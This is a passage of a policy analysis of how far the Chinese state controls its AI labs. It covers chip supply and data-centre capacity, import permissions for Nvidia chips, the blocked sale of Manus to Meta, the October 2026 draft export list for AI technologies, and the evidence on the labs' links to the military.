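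China's largest sites are much smaller than the largest American one. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, so matching Colossus 2 would take about 14 sites the size of Horinger. These would need almost 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, but Huawei had sold only about 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Their combined capacity would be about 40% of the computing power ChinaTalk estimates Chinese users can access, and nearly two-thirds of the amount inside China. Spreading that capacity across 14 sites would also create the communication problems described above.

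Horinger is growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the next building there will take about two years to go from its first walls to full operation. Huawei also has to obtain the chips to fill it.

### Instructions about Nvidia chips

Chinese officials have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips, with varying firmness. Fortune (2025) reported in August that authorities had urged local agencies to use homegrown chips, citing security and uncertainty about American policy. The following month, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering one Nvidia model, the RTX Pro 6000D. This was a direct instruction to private companies, but it covered only one product, and they may have had little interest in buying it.

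The strictest instruction applied to data centres that received state money. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* summarises a reported order that they use only domestic AI chips. Reuters, which broke the story in November 2025, reported that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The state attached this condition to its own funding, much as it does with research grants. The order did not cover data centres that private companies paid for themselves.

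Officials have also made exceptions. In January 2026 Reuters reported, again from unnamed sources, that Beijing had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200, a much better chip, and had given DeepSeek conditional permission. ChinaTalk later described the H200 orders as being in regulatory limbo. In September the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many RTX PRO 5500 chips they planned to buy and told some companies it intended to approve the purchases, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), which relays a report in The Information.

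If these reports are right, Beijing decides on imports chip by chip and company by company. That gives it real influence over a lab's computing power, because officials can approve one company's order and delay another's. The ministry also learns what each company wants. But a permit only lets a company buy chips with its own money and use them as it likes. None of the reports describes officials telling a company to hand over chips, or giving a chosen lab chips that another had ordered.

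By the end of 2026, two years of Chinese encouragement had evidently not persuaded the three giants to give up Nvidia. In their 2027 budgets, they still planned to spend tens of billions of yuan on its hardware and services, much of it abroad, and they began to redirect the money only after Washington tightened its rules.

### How DeepSeek came to use Huawei chips

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after its R1 model became famous that January. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them but ran into repeated technical problems, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference (running a finished model). The Wall Street Journal's sources instead blamed a chip shortage for DeepSeek's delayed release that year. Both explanations may be true, since a lab that loses months to failed training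 runs has a greater need for scarce Nvidia chips.

This is one of the few reported cases in which what officials wanted conflicted with a lab's technical interests. DeepSeek seriously tried to follow the officials' suggestion, which probably delayed its work. When the attempt failed, it went back to the American chips, and there are no reports that it was punished. The request therefore had some influence, but DeepSeek made the final decision.

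The next attempt went better. On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4, which it had adapted to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei said its chips had been used in some of the training, according to Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*. That could refer to different stages of training. The most demanding is pre-training, when a model first learns from trillions of words and code fragments. The later stages are easier to run on Huawei's hardware. A team including Huawei completed one of these later stages for V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

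Before the release, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used American chips and planned to claim publicly that it had trained the model on Huawei's (The Standard, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*). The official had a political interest in saying so, as DeepSeek did in denying it. The safest conclusion is Cunningham's, that Huawei chips could plausibly handle most of DeepSeek's inference and later-stage training, but no public evidence establishes that V4's pre-training ran on them.

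Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. In the leaked minutes, Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said he was buying from Huawei mainly to support a domestic hardware industry. The minutes also record DeepSeek's total computing power as about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

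Liang's wish to support Chinese hardware could equally reflect patriotism or obedience to orders he expected from the state. He reportedly thought Huawei's newest systems were comparable to Nvidia's in price and performance, in which case he was giving up little. Cunningham agrees about inference, where he thinks three to five Ascend chips can replace one of Nvidia's best, but he estimates that training takes eight to ten.

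The allocation is evidence against special treatment. If Beijing had chosen DeepSeek as its national champion and could direct Huawei's sales, the lab should have been near the front of the queue. The planned data centre in Inner Mongolia may change this. Its 160,000 chips would be ten times the earlier allocation and a fifth of the Ascend 950s that Huawei had planned to ship. If Huawei delivers them while larger customers with older orders are still waiting, there will be good reason to ask whether the state set the order of delivery.

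### How much would count as centralised

It is reasonable to call ownership centralised if one operator has more than half of China's computing power, since it would then have more than all its competitors combined. Those competitors could still train large models. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s, available for much of a year, could support the development of a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3. That is 25,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% to 2% of ChinaTalk's total.

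Suppose one operator took half of the 2.8 million, and the remaining labs used four-fifths of their share to serve customers. Those labs would still have 280,000 H100-equivalents for research, enough for at least five programmes of that size. The operator would need about 90% of the total to leave room for only one or two. Training models is taking increasing amounts of computing power, so these thresholds will fall unless China's supply of chips grows as quickly.

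Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is an example of how little computing power a competitor needs. The food delivery company trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, and Cunningham estimates this took about 33 days. If the chips were Ascend 910Bs, as he thinks likely, the cluster had less than 1% of China's computing power. The model was well behind the leaders, but no central authority had to assemble the chips.

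No one can calculate the largest operator's share from the available data. ChinaTalk breaks down its total by the source of the chips, not by owner, and Epoch AI's page on AI chip owners puts all Chinese customers in one group. Horinger alone has about 3% of ChinaTalk's total, but both numbers are uncertain and its share could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 8%. If Huawei's Wuhu site is about the same size, the two together have around 6%. Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance may own many more chips elsewhere.

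Huawei would need about eleven sites the size of Horinger to own half of the computing power inside China. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to be as large, one of which belongs to another company. Eight or nine more sites of that size would be difficult to hide from satellites. A holding spread across hundreds of ordinary data centres would be much easier to miss, but also much less useful for training a single model.

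## State approval of foreign deals, technology exports and model releases

The party-state can now intervene when a Chinese lab seeks foreign investors, foreign customers or a foreign buyer, even if the state owns none of the lab's shares. It used this power most openly against Manus, a start-up that had already left China.

### Manus and the power to undo a sale

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. It became famous in the spring of 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company and build the agent into its own products. The Straits Times reported a price of about $2 billion. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, gives a range of $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

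Several ministries opened an investigation within two weeks of the announcement. In April 2026 the NDRC office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to cancel it. Manus said in August that it had ended the deal and would be an independent company again.

The legal basis was China's security review of foreign investment. Under measures in force since 2021, the review covers both direct and indirect investment in China, and the review office can order investors to reverse a completed deal. The coverage of indirect investment mattered because the American buyer was acquiring a company based in Singapore. In Rong's account, Manus had developed its technology in China, set up a shell company in Singapore and sold the package to an American giant. A research institute at Fudan University called this "bathing" a company, or washing off its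 Chinese origins, before taking it overseas.

Chinese officials could not easily force a buyer in California and a seller in Singapore to obey. The exit ban on Manus's two founders probably gave the officials much of their leverage. Export law was another source of pressure. Three people told Reuters that the authorities were investigating whether Manus and other AI start-ups that moved abroad had broken export controls, The Straits Times reported.

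The state ruled out Meta as the owner of Manus, but it does not seem to have chosen a new one. In July, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of Shanghai's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference, repeated a report that Tencent was buying Manus for more than Meta had offered. The report fits poorly with Manus's statement a month later that it was independent, and with its later fundraising. Tencent may have considered a purchase, or the rumour may have confused an investment with a takeover.

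### Money leaving China and money coming in

The security review applied only once a foreign buyer had appeared. The outbound investment rules, issued in early June 2026 and in force since 1 July, can apply earlier. They cover overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data, and also restrict sending technical staff abroad. In Rong's view, they control what AI companies do with their people and shares, while the export list defines which technologies are too important to export. If the rules had been in force a year earlier, officials might have been able to stop Manus from moving to Singapore, months before Meta made its offer.

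There is much less evidence of new limits on foreign money in Chinese labs. One unnamed source told Reuters that officials had raised the possibility of restricting who could fund domestic AI start-ups. As relayed by The Straits Times, the source did not single out American investors or report a decision. There is better evidence that regulators have pressed companies such as StepFun to give up their foreign holding structures, which has a similar effect because American venture funds usually invest through those structures.

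Companies have reasons to want foreign shareholders. Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who attended the Shanghai conference, was told that central and local governments were seeking shares in start-ups. Firms that planned to expand overseas often resisted, because a state shareholder can put off foreign customers. A rule that kept out foreign investors would weaken these firms' bargaining position, though DeepSeek's October round suggests that the most sought-after labs could still set their own terms.

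| Rules | What they apply to | Deciding body | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign investment security review | A foreign investor buys into a Chinese business, directly or indirectly | Review office in the NDRC | In force; used against Manus in April 2026 |
| Outbound investment rules | A Chinese investor takes money, technology or data abroad | Central and local authorities | In force since 1 July 2026 |
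| Limits on who may fund AI start-ups | Investment in domestic AI companies | Unknown | Reportedly discussed in mid-2026 |
| Technology export list | A company transfers listed technology out of China | Commerce and science ministries | AI additions published in draft on 16 October 2026; registration in force since that day |

### The summer meetings

In June and early July 2026, the Commerce Ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Officials from the NDRC also attended. People who described the meetings to Reuters said the discussion covered closed, open and unreleased models. One of them said officials had also talked about making any leak or theft of a company's AI technology an offence under national security law. Nothing was settled, and two of the sources thought any limits might apply only to future models.

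According to the Straits Times, one motive for the talks was that officials were deeply worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and feared that Washington would use it against China. The American government had cut off foreigners' access to Mythos in June. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that models this capable were strategic goods, and that China should keep its own under control.

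A group of Chinese legal experts had already discussed how such a system might work. At a roundtable in May, which an official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised, they proposed three tiers:

- Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to make a simple filing.
- More advanced technology would go through a security review.
- The most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or restricted to use within China.

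The third tier would be a true veto over release. But these were lawyers' proposals, and publication in a court journal does not make them government policy.

The heads of Chinese labs told Graylin at the Shanghai conference in mid-July that the government had put no pressure on them to close their models, and that Alibaba had kept some of its models closed for business reasons. Graylin offered three explanations for the conflict with the press reports. The labs might not know about the plans yet, officials might disagree with one another, or the planned restriction might be narrower than a general move away from open models.

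Later events support the third explanation best. The ministries began work on the new export list in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies about it, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. At least some of the labs therefore knew what was coming. Two lawyers involved in the discussions told the account that the technical criteria had changed over several months to keep up with the industry, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. The lab leaders may still have told Graylin the truth, since officials can consult a company about export rules without asking it to close its models. But the lab leaders also had reason to reassure a foreign visitor, because a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad.

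### The draft export list

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部 2026). Twenty-three of them concern AI, and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The catalogue has existed since 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

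The July reports were right that the Commerce Ministry was preparing controls on advanced models, but the draft is considerably milder than they suggested. It would still let foreigners use Chinese models online, and is meant to control who obtains the technology behind them. The main AI entries below combine Rong's account of the draft's technical annex with examples the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson gave on the day of publication.

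| Technology | Condition in the draft | Proposed treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large models | Trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited |
| Large models | Trained on "important data", a less sensitive category | Restricted |
| Core technology of large models | At least 10²⁶ operations of computing, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or among the world's ten most capable | Restricted |
| Agents | High-performing, and used mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Prohibited |
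| Agents | High scores in planning, teamwork or the use of tools; for example, at least 60 agents working at once | Restricted |
| Computing clusters | Methods for linking and managing at least 10,000 AI chips | Restricted |
| Cyber tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited |
| Cyber tools | AI that helps to find software flaws | Restricted |

A large model's core technology needs to meet only one of the three conditions in the third row. The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations is high by Chinese standards. With chips running at 40% of their top speed, Huawei's Horinger site would take about five weeks to reach it, and the cluster that trained Meituan's LongCat 2.0 would take almost six months. LongCat's training run was much shorter, so it was probably far below the threshold, and the model is also too small to meet the size condition.

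The leading labs meet the size condition more easily. Rong says Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the global top ten.

The ranking condition is the hardest to apply. It refers to performance, use or efficiency, but the draft doesn't say which rankings count, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). A lab can't be sure where a model will rank until others have tested it, and by then the lab may already have published the weights. A cautious lab would assume any new flagship model might be covered.

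The data conditions give officials more discretion than the size conditions. The state decides which data counts as "core" or "important", and the draft covers any model trained on either, whatever its size. A lab that trains on trillions of words from the internet may struggle to prove that none came from a protected source.

### Access and transfer

The spokesperson said the test was whether restricted technology moved from China to another country. Suppose a German bank wants to use a Chinese lab's restricted model. If the bank's staff send questions to the lab's servers through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), the model stays where it is and the lab needs no export licence. If the lab installs the full unpublished model on the bank's servers in Frankfurt, it is exporting the technology and needs a licence. The controls do not cover small versions that run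 on a customer's own phone or laptop.

A lab that runs the model overseas on its own cloud would also be exporting it, but could get an automatic licence. The ministry describes this as close to export on filing, without waiting for a decision. It offers the same treatment for open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources, and computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad.

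Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing would rather keep research and intellectual property at home and sell access abroad. The draft fits that description well because it protects the export business that labs most want to expand, while making it harder for a foreign company to buy what it needs to build a rival.

It is harder to tell how the draft rules apply to rented servers. Researchers at major labs have asked whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned machines overseas, according to a person briefed on the matter, cited by EconoTimes via Reuters. The answer could matter more to the labs than anything else in the draft, because they depend heavily on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If moving an unfinished model to a rented cluster in Malaysia counts as an export, the Commerce Ministry would gain some control over how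 labs train their models as well as what they sell.

### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

Although the list was only a draft, one duty took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register on a Commerce Ministry website before it exports any of the 40 technologies. This applies to selling the technology to a foreign party, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign party take ownership or control of the company that holds it. The ministry can add other kinds of transfer by notice. Exports already under way on 16 October are also covered.

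The form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. As the announcement describes it, the form does not cover how the lab trained the model. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is covered, which gives them a reason to register in doubtful cases. If a company wrongly decides not to register, an executive might also be barred from leaving China, since Order 841 allows exit bans for some export-control violations.

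DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first labs known to have completed registration. Yuyuan Tantian announced on 22 October, six days after the requirement began, that both had registered and then released models openly and licensed them for use abroad. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) adds that MiniMax's registration covered some recent models and some not yet released.

AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), a Reuters story, said the two companies had won state approval, but the Chinese-language accounts say they completed registration. Approval implies that officials could have refused, whereas the announcement gives them no power to reject a registration and sets no waiting period. Officials may still have discussed the models with both companies before CCTV's affiliate publicised the result. The six-day turnaround suggests that any such discussion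 was short or took place before the draft appeared.

Publicity was probably part of the purpose. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, described anxiety abroad that Beijing might cut off the cheap open models that many start-ups and research institutions had come to rely on. Naming two famous labs that had got through the process was an effective way to reassure foreign customers. It also showed other Chinese labs that they were expected to register.

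The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The announcement set no date for a final list, and registration remains compulsory until one takes effect. The final list may take effect with little warning, since a revision of the same catalogue in July 2025 applied from the day the ministries published it. The ministries could also change any of the October conditions in the final version. Open releases had not stopped by early December, when anyone could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model.

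### One open release under the draft rules

Imagine that a lab in Hangzhou has trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and wants to publish its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them. If the ministries adopted the October draft unchanged, the release would go as follows:

1. The lab trains and tests the model in China. Nothing has left the country, so the export rules do not apply. If the lab also wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to file the model with the internet regulator.
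2. The lab checks the prohibited entries. If it trained the model on core data, it cannot export the model, and the automatic licence for open-source releases would presumably not help.
3. The lab compares the model with the restricted entries. At 2.5 trillion parameters the model is covered, whatever its ranking or the computing power it took to train.
4. The lab applies for an automatic licence because it is publishing the weights. Officials learn about the model before the public does, but should let the release go ahead as soon as they receive the filing.
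5. The lab uploads the weights. The model is now in the public domain as the draft defines it, and the controls no longer apply to what the lab has published. A company in Frankfurt can download the model and run it on its own servers without asking anyone in China.
6. The lab keeps its training data, its training code and an improved version for paying customers. None of these is public, so the restrictions still apply to any that meet the conditions. If the Frankfurt company wants the improved version on its own servers, the lab needs an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse.

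Until the final list takes effect, registration replaces the licence in the fourth and sixth steps. The registration form is a poor fit for open releases because it has fields for a recipient and a destination, and a lab that publishes weights has neither. DeepSeek and MiniMax still registered open releases, which suggests that they or the ministry regard an open-source licence as a licence for use abroad.

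The fifth step favours open labs over closed ones. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is larger than DeepSeek's V4-Pro and is closed, so Rong concludes that it cannot benefit from the public-domain exemption. DeepSeek published V4-Pro's weights months before the draft appeared. Baidu would need permission to install ERNIE on a foreign customer's servers, while anyone can already install DeepSeek's model there. A lab that found licences slow or uncertain could avoid the problem by publishing its weights, so the draft might encourage openness, at least while the automatic licence lasts.

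### Veto or advance knowledge

The registration duty gives the state little more than advance knowledge. The spokesperson said it was meant to gauge demand for exporting these technologies and to guard against risks. Officials can now learn that a lab plans to open a model before it does so, as they apparently did with MiniMax. A lab would not have to register a model that it sells only within China or only through an API.

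If the final list resembles the draft, officials would gain a veto over private transfers, such as a lab selling its training methods to a foreign company or installing an unpublished frontier model on a foreign customer's machines. Companies would also find it harder to repeat what Manus did, because a change to foreign ownership would count as an export of whatever listed technology the company held. Giving the same two ministries this power over every lab in the country would be a clear step towards centralisation.

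Open-weight models are different because once a lab publishes weights on the internet, people abroad can download them too. A state that can refuse an export licence for an open release can therefore prevent the release, although the lab could still run the model as an online service at home and abroad. The draft differs from the third tier of the legal experts' scheme only in promising an automatic licence.

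Whether that promise holds depends more on the leadership's interests than on the text. The ministry says that automatic licensing will "basically" allow export on filing, which leaves room for exceptions, and it intends to keep adjusting the list as technology develops. But the leadership has good reasons to keep its word. Xi promoted open-source AI in his speech at the Shanghai conference, and the ministry has offered easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. A sudden ban would damage China's standing with these countries and lose the labs foreign customers, and it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

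The most likely exception is a model with strong hacking skills. Officials' fear of Mythos prompted the summer meetings, and the draft restricts AI that finds software flaws and prohibits AI that writes malicious code. A general-purpose model good enough at both could be prohibited, and no automatic licence would lift the prohibition. If a Chinese lab trains such a model and announces that it will publish the weights, outsiders will be able to observe a conflict between the lab's interests and the state's.

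Thorbecke judges that Beijing is not shutting off the outflow but is making clear that it can. This is right about the direction of policy but slightly overstates Beijing's current legal powers. The October measures gave officials advance knowledge of some releases. Adopting the draft list would let them veto private exports and, if they also withdrew the automatic licence, open releases. Neither the registration duty nor the draft list gives them any say over which models a lab trains on its own machines in China.

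## Links between the AI labs and the military

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, the Chinese military can download them like anyone else. A DeepSeek model running on a military computer therefore does not show that DeepSeek works for the military, let alone that the military directs its research. To judge either claim, an observer needs to know how the military obtained the model.

### Military-civil fusion

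Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of drawing on civilian companies and universities to strengthen China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defence programme. The policy is meant to bring civilian technology into the military and to make the state arms companies compete for contracts. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but their goals for the defence industry have stayed the same.

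Much of the labs' work with the military comes through tenders. The PLA publishes a request, companies and universities bid, and the PLA announces the winner. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024, found that the PLA wanted software to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from many sources. Suppliers can earn higher margins than in the civilian market, and a public contract may lead to secret ones. The tender system does not oblige companies to bid, but every company has a duty to assist intelligence work.

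### How a model reaches the armed forces

| Route | What the lab has agreed to | What the route shows about state control of the lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct contract | The work in the contract, normally knowing who the customer is | The military sets the terms of that project, but not necessarily of the lab's other research |
| State contractor | Possibly nothing; the contractor may have bought the lab's help or just downloaded the model | Little, since the state controls the contractor |
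| University laboratory | Nothing, unless the lab is a partner in the project | Little, since the university is a separate public body |
| Download of open weights | Only the terms of the licence | Nothing; a foreign army could do the same |

A military engineer can download the model, copy it to a network with no internet connection and adapt it using military documents. The lab receives no requests, so it cannot see what users ask, and it cannot switch the model off.

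A licence gives a lab little protection. DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use. A month later the lab published R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such ban. The change is only weak evidence that DeepSeek wanted military customers, because commercial users prefer the MIT licence for being short and familiar.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work, which Meta's terms forbade. Meta's case shows that military use of a model, whether American or Chinese, is not by itself evidence that the lab behind it works with the PLA.

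### Who wins the contracts

The best public evidence on direct contracts comes from 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced AI-related awards between January 2023 and December 2024. McFaul and colleagues identified 1,560 winners and examined the 338 that won at least twice. The table's two counts for state-owned enterprises are calculated from the study's other figures.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers with at least two contracts | Contracts won | Disclosed value | Average value |
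| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies that report no state owner | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

State-owned enterprises won about 63% of the disclosed money. Companies that reported no state owner won more contracts, but mostly small ones. Similarly, an earlier CSET study found that most of the PLA's AI suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. However, McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies said about their own ownership, and they expect many that reported no state owner to have informal ties to the state.

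Many of these suppliers make drones, simulators or software for analysing sensor data, and have little in common with a lab that sells chatbots. Sichuan Tengden, for example, sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force. Its founder had been a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in the company.

The closest link to a well-known AI company is iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, more than any other supplier without a reported state owner. They included contracts for a speech-processing and translation system and for decision-support software. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek, the speech company on the science ministry's "national team", until 2021, when iFlytek sold its shares, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. So at least one company closely tied to a major AI developer has knowingly worked for the military.

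No frontier lab is among the suppliers that McFaul and colleagues discuss. This is only weak evidence that the labs had no contracts, because the notices exclude classified purchases and the study did not look closely at the roughly 1,200 suppliers that won only one contract. The data also end a month before R1 made DeepSeek famous.

Public contracts probably give the PLA little influence over a frontier lab because the sums are small. Awards with a stated value totalled $535.5 million over two years, about 3% of what DeepSeek raised from investors in October 2026. A lab with that much money would be unlikely to change its research plans for a contract worth $170,000.

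### Universities with military customers

Nearly half of the research institutions' contracts went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and to the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of seven universities with close ties to the defence industry. Ordinary civilian universities also won contracts, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong University and seven for Tsinghua University. One of Tsinghua's was for software that generates simulated targets for drones.

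Tsinghua is relevant because of its ties to Zhipu. The contract titles that McFaul and colleagues quote do not mention Zhipu, and a Tsinghua professor who accepts military work does not commit the company to anything. However, people and ideas can still move between the university and the company.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of American technology to Zhipu, saying that its research advanced China's military modernisation. The department published only a brief reason, and Zhipu said this had no factual basis. A month later, Zhipu was the only one of the five leading start-ups that WireScreen marked as subject to such restrictions. In March 2025 the department added the Beijing state laboratory BAAI to the same export restriction list.

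Academic papers can also make a lab look more involved than it is. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a PLA university had tested a military system on Baidu's Ernie chatbot. Baidu's shares fell by more than 10%. The company said that it had no connection with the researchers and that they would have used the public version. The military users in Anthropic's September 2026 report seem to have used Moonshot's chatbot in much the same way.

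### The claims about DeepSeek and Qwen

Military interest in DeepSeek grew quickly after R1 came out. In February 2025 the state arms company Norinco showed a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, and reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders from that year named DeepSeek and one named Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds.

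A download could explain all of these cases. It is the most likely explanation for the Norinco vehicle, which appeared only weeks after R1, leaving little time for a joint project. Similarly, if an army hospital issues a tender for a server that runs DeepSeek, any contractor can supply the machine and install the free model on it.

In June 2025 an anonymous senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that this support went beyond making its models openly available. The official said that the procurement records of the PLA and related bodies mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not verify the records, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions.

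The 150 mentions are weak evidence that DeepSeek consented, for the same reason the tenders are. The technology services would prove consent, because someone at DeepSeek would have had to agree to provide them. However, the official released no contract and did not say what the services were. Helping a military institute install a published model would be a real link to the armed forces, but it would not change DeepSeek's research agenda.

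### The Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of "Chinese military companies", which now has 188 entries. Tencent had been on it since 2025, according to Fortune (2026). None of the five leading start-ups was added in June, a year after the accusation against DeepSeek. That may be because the list covers only companies that operate in the United States.

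A company does not have to make weapons or sell anything to the PLA to qualify. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the test. The company must operate directly or indirectly in the United States and engage in commercial services, manufacturing, production or exporting. It must also meet one of two conditions:

- Chinese military, security or certain other government bodies own or control it, directly or indirectly, or it is affiliated with them or acts on their behalf.
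- The Pentagon has identified it as a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base", in the statutory wording quoted by the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court.

The statute's examples of contributors include companies with a military production licence and companies affiliated with China's industry ministry, for instance through research projects. According to *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026), the Pentagon relied on claims that Alibaba was affiliated with that ministry and with the commission that holds the central government's shares in state companies. Neither ground concerns weapons, military contracts or soldiers' use of Qwen.

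Alibaba sued the same month. It said it had an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with the commission, and that it dealt with the ministry only because every company in China has to. "A regulator is not an affiliate," it told the court. Baidu said there was "no credible justification" for its listing, according to *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

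Alibaba's argument is strong if regulation is its only tie to the ministry, because if regulation alone counted as affiliation, an American company's Chinese subsidiary would be affiliated too. The argument is weaker if Alibaba and the ministry also run joint research projects, which the statute covers. The ownership condition could cover even more companies. The Pentagon listed the drug-services company WuXi AppTec partly because the state-assets commission indirectly owned some of it. WireScreen traced 1.3% of Moonshot's Beijing company to the same commission, so Moonshot might also qualify for listing if it operates in the United States.

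In 2025 an American court upheld the Pentagon's listing of the drone maker DJI. According to the law firm White & Case, the judge relied on DJI's status as a technology centre recognised by the NDRC and on the clear military applications of its drones. In August 2026 the appeals court partly reversed the ruling because it found "no publicly stated rationale" for believing that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, DroneLife reported. It sent the question back to the lower court, which may now examine the classified record, and DJI remains on the list.

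WuXi AppTec won an injunction against its listing that month. Alibaba won a narrower one in October, according to *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). A judge stopped the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies for doing business with Alibaba's lobbyists, but left Alibaba on the list while its main case continues.

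In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo in which officials separately accused Alibaba of helping Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. Alibaba denied the accusation, and the newspaper could not verify it. If it is true, the Pentagon would have a far better reason to list Alibaba than the company's dealings with a ministry.

### What counts as involvement

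Triolo's conclusion was almost the opposite of the Pentagon's. He wrote that there was "no evidence" of deep involvement by Chinese AI labs in the country's military-industrial complex. He contrasted them with American labs, whose models the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies use, and noted that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China.

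Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Triolo was looking for staff, contracts and joint operations, while an affiliation with a civilian ministry can be enough to meet the Pentagon's legal definition of a military company. Alibaba could therefore meet that definition even if none of its engineers worked for the PLA. Similarly, people who count any military use of a model as involvement will include DeepSeek, while those who require the lab's agreement will want to see a contract first.

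The rest of the disagreement is factual and concerns whether DeepSeek provided services to PLA institutions and whether Alibaba helped with operations against American targets. Documents could settle both questions, but the American government has not published any.

Triolo's claim that there is "no evidence" is too strong. An anonymous official's allegation is evidence, though weak, and iFlytek Digital's contracts are good evidence about a company close to one AI developer. It would be more accurate to say that no public document shows a frontier lab deeply involved in military work.

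Different incentives to disclose military work also weaken his comparison with America. American labs often announce their defence contracts, which can help them win more government business. A Chinese lab that did so could lose foreign customers and access to American technology. The public record would therefore show fewer military ties in China than in America even if the real number were the same. The threat of sanctions may also have kept some Chinese labs out of military work altogether, and it is impossible to tell from the public record whether a lab with no known ties avoided such work or concealed it.

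### Research orders from the military

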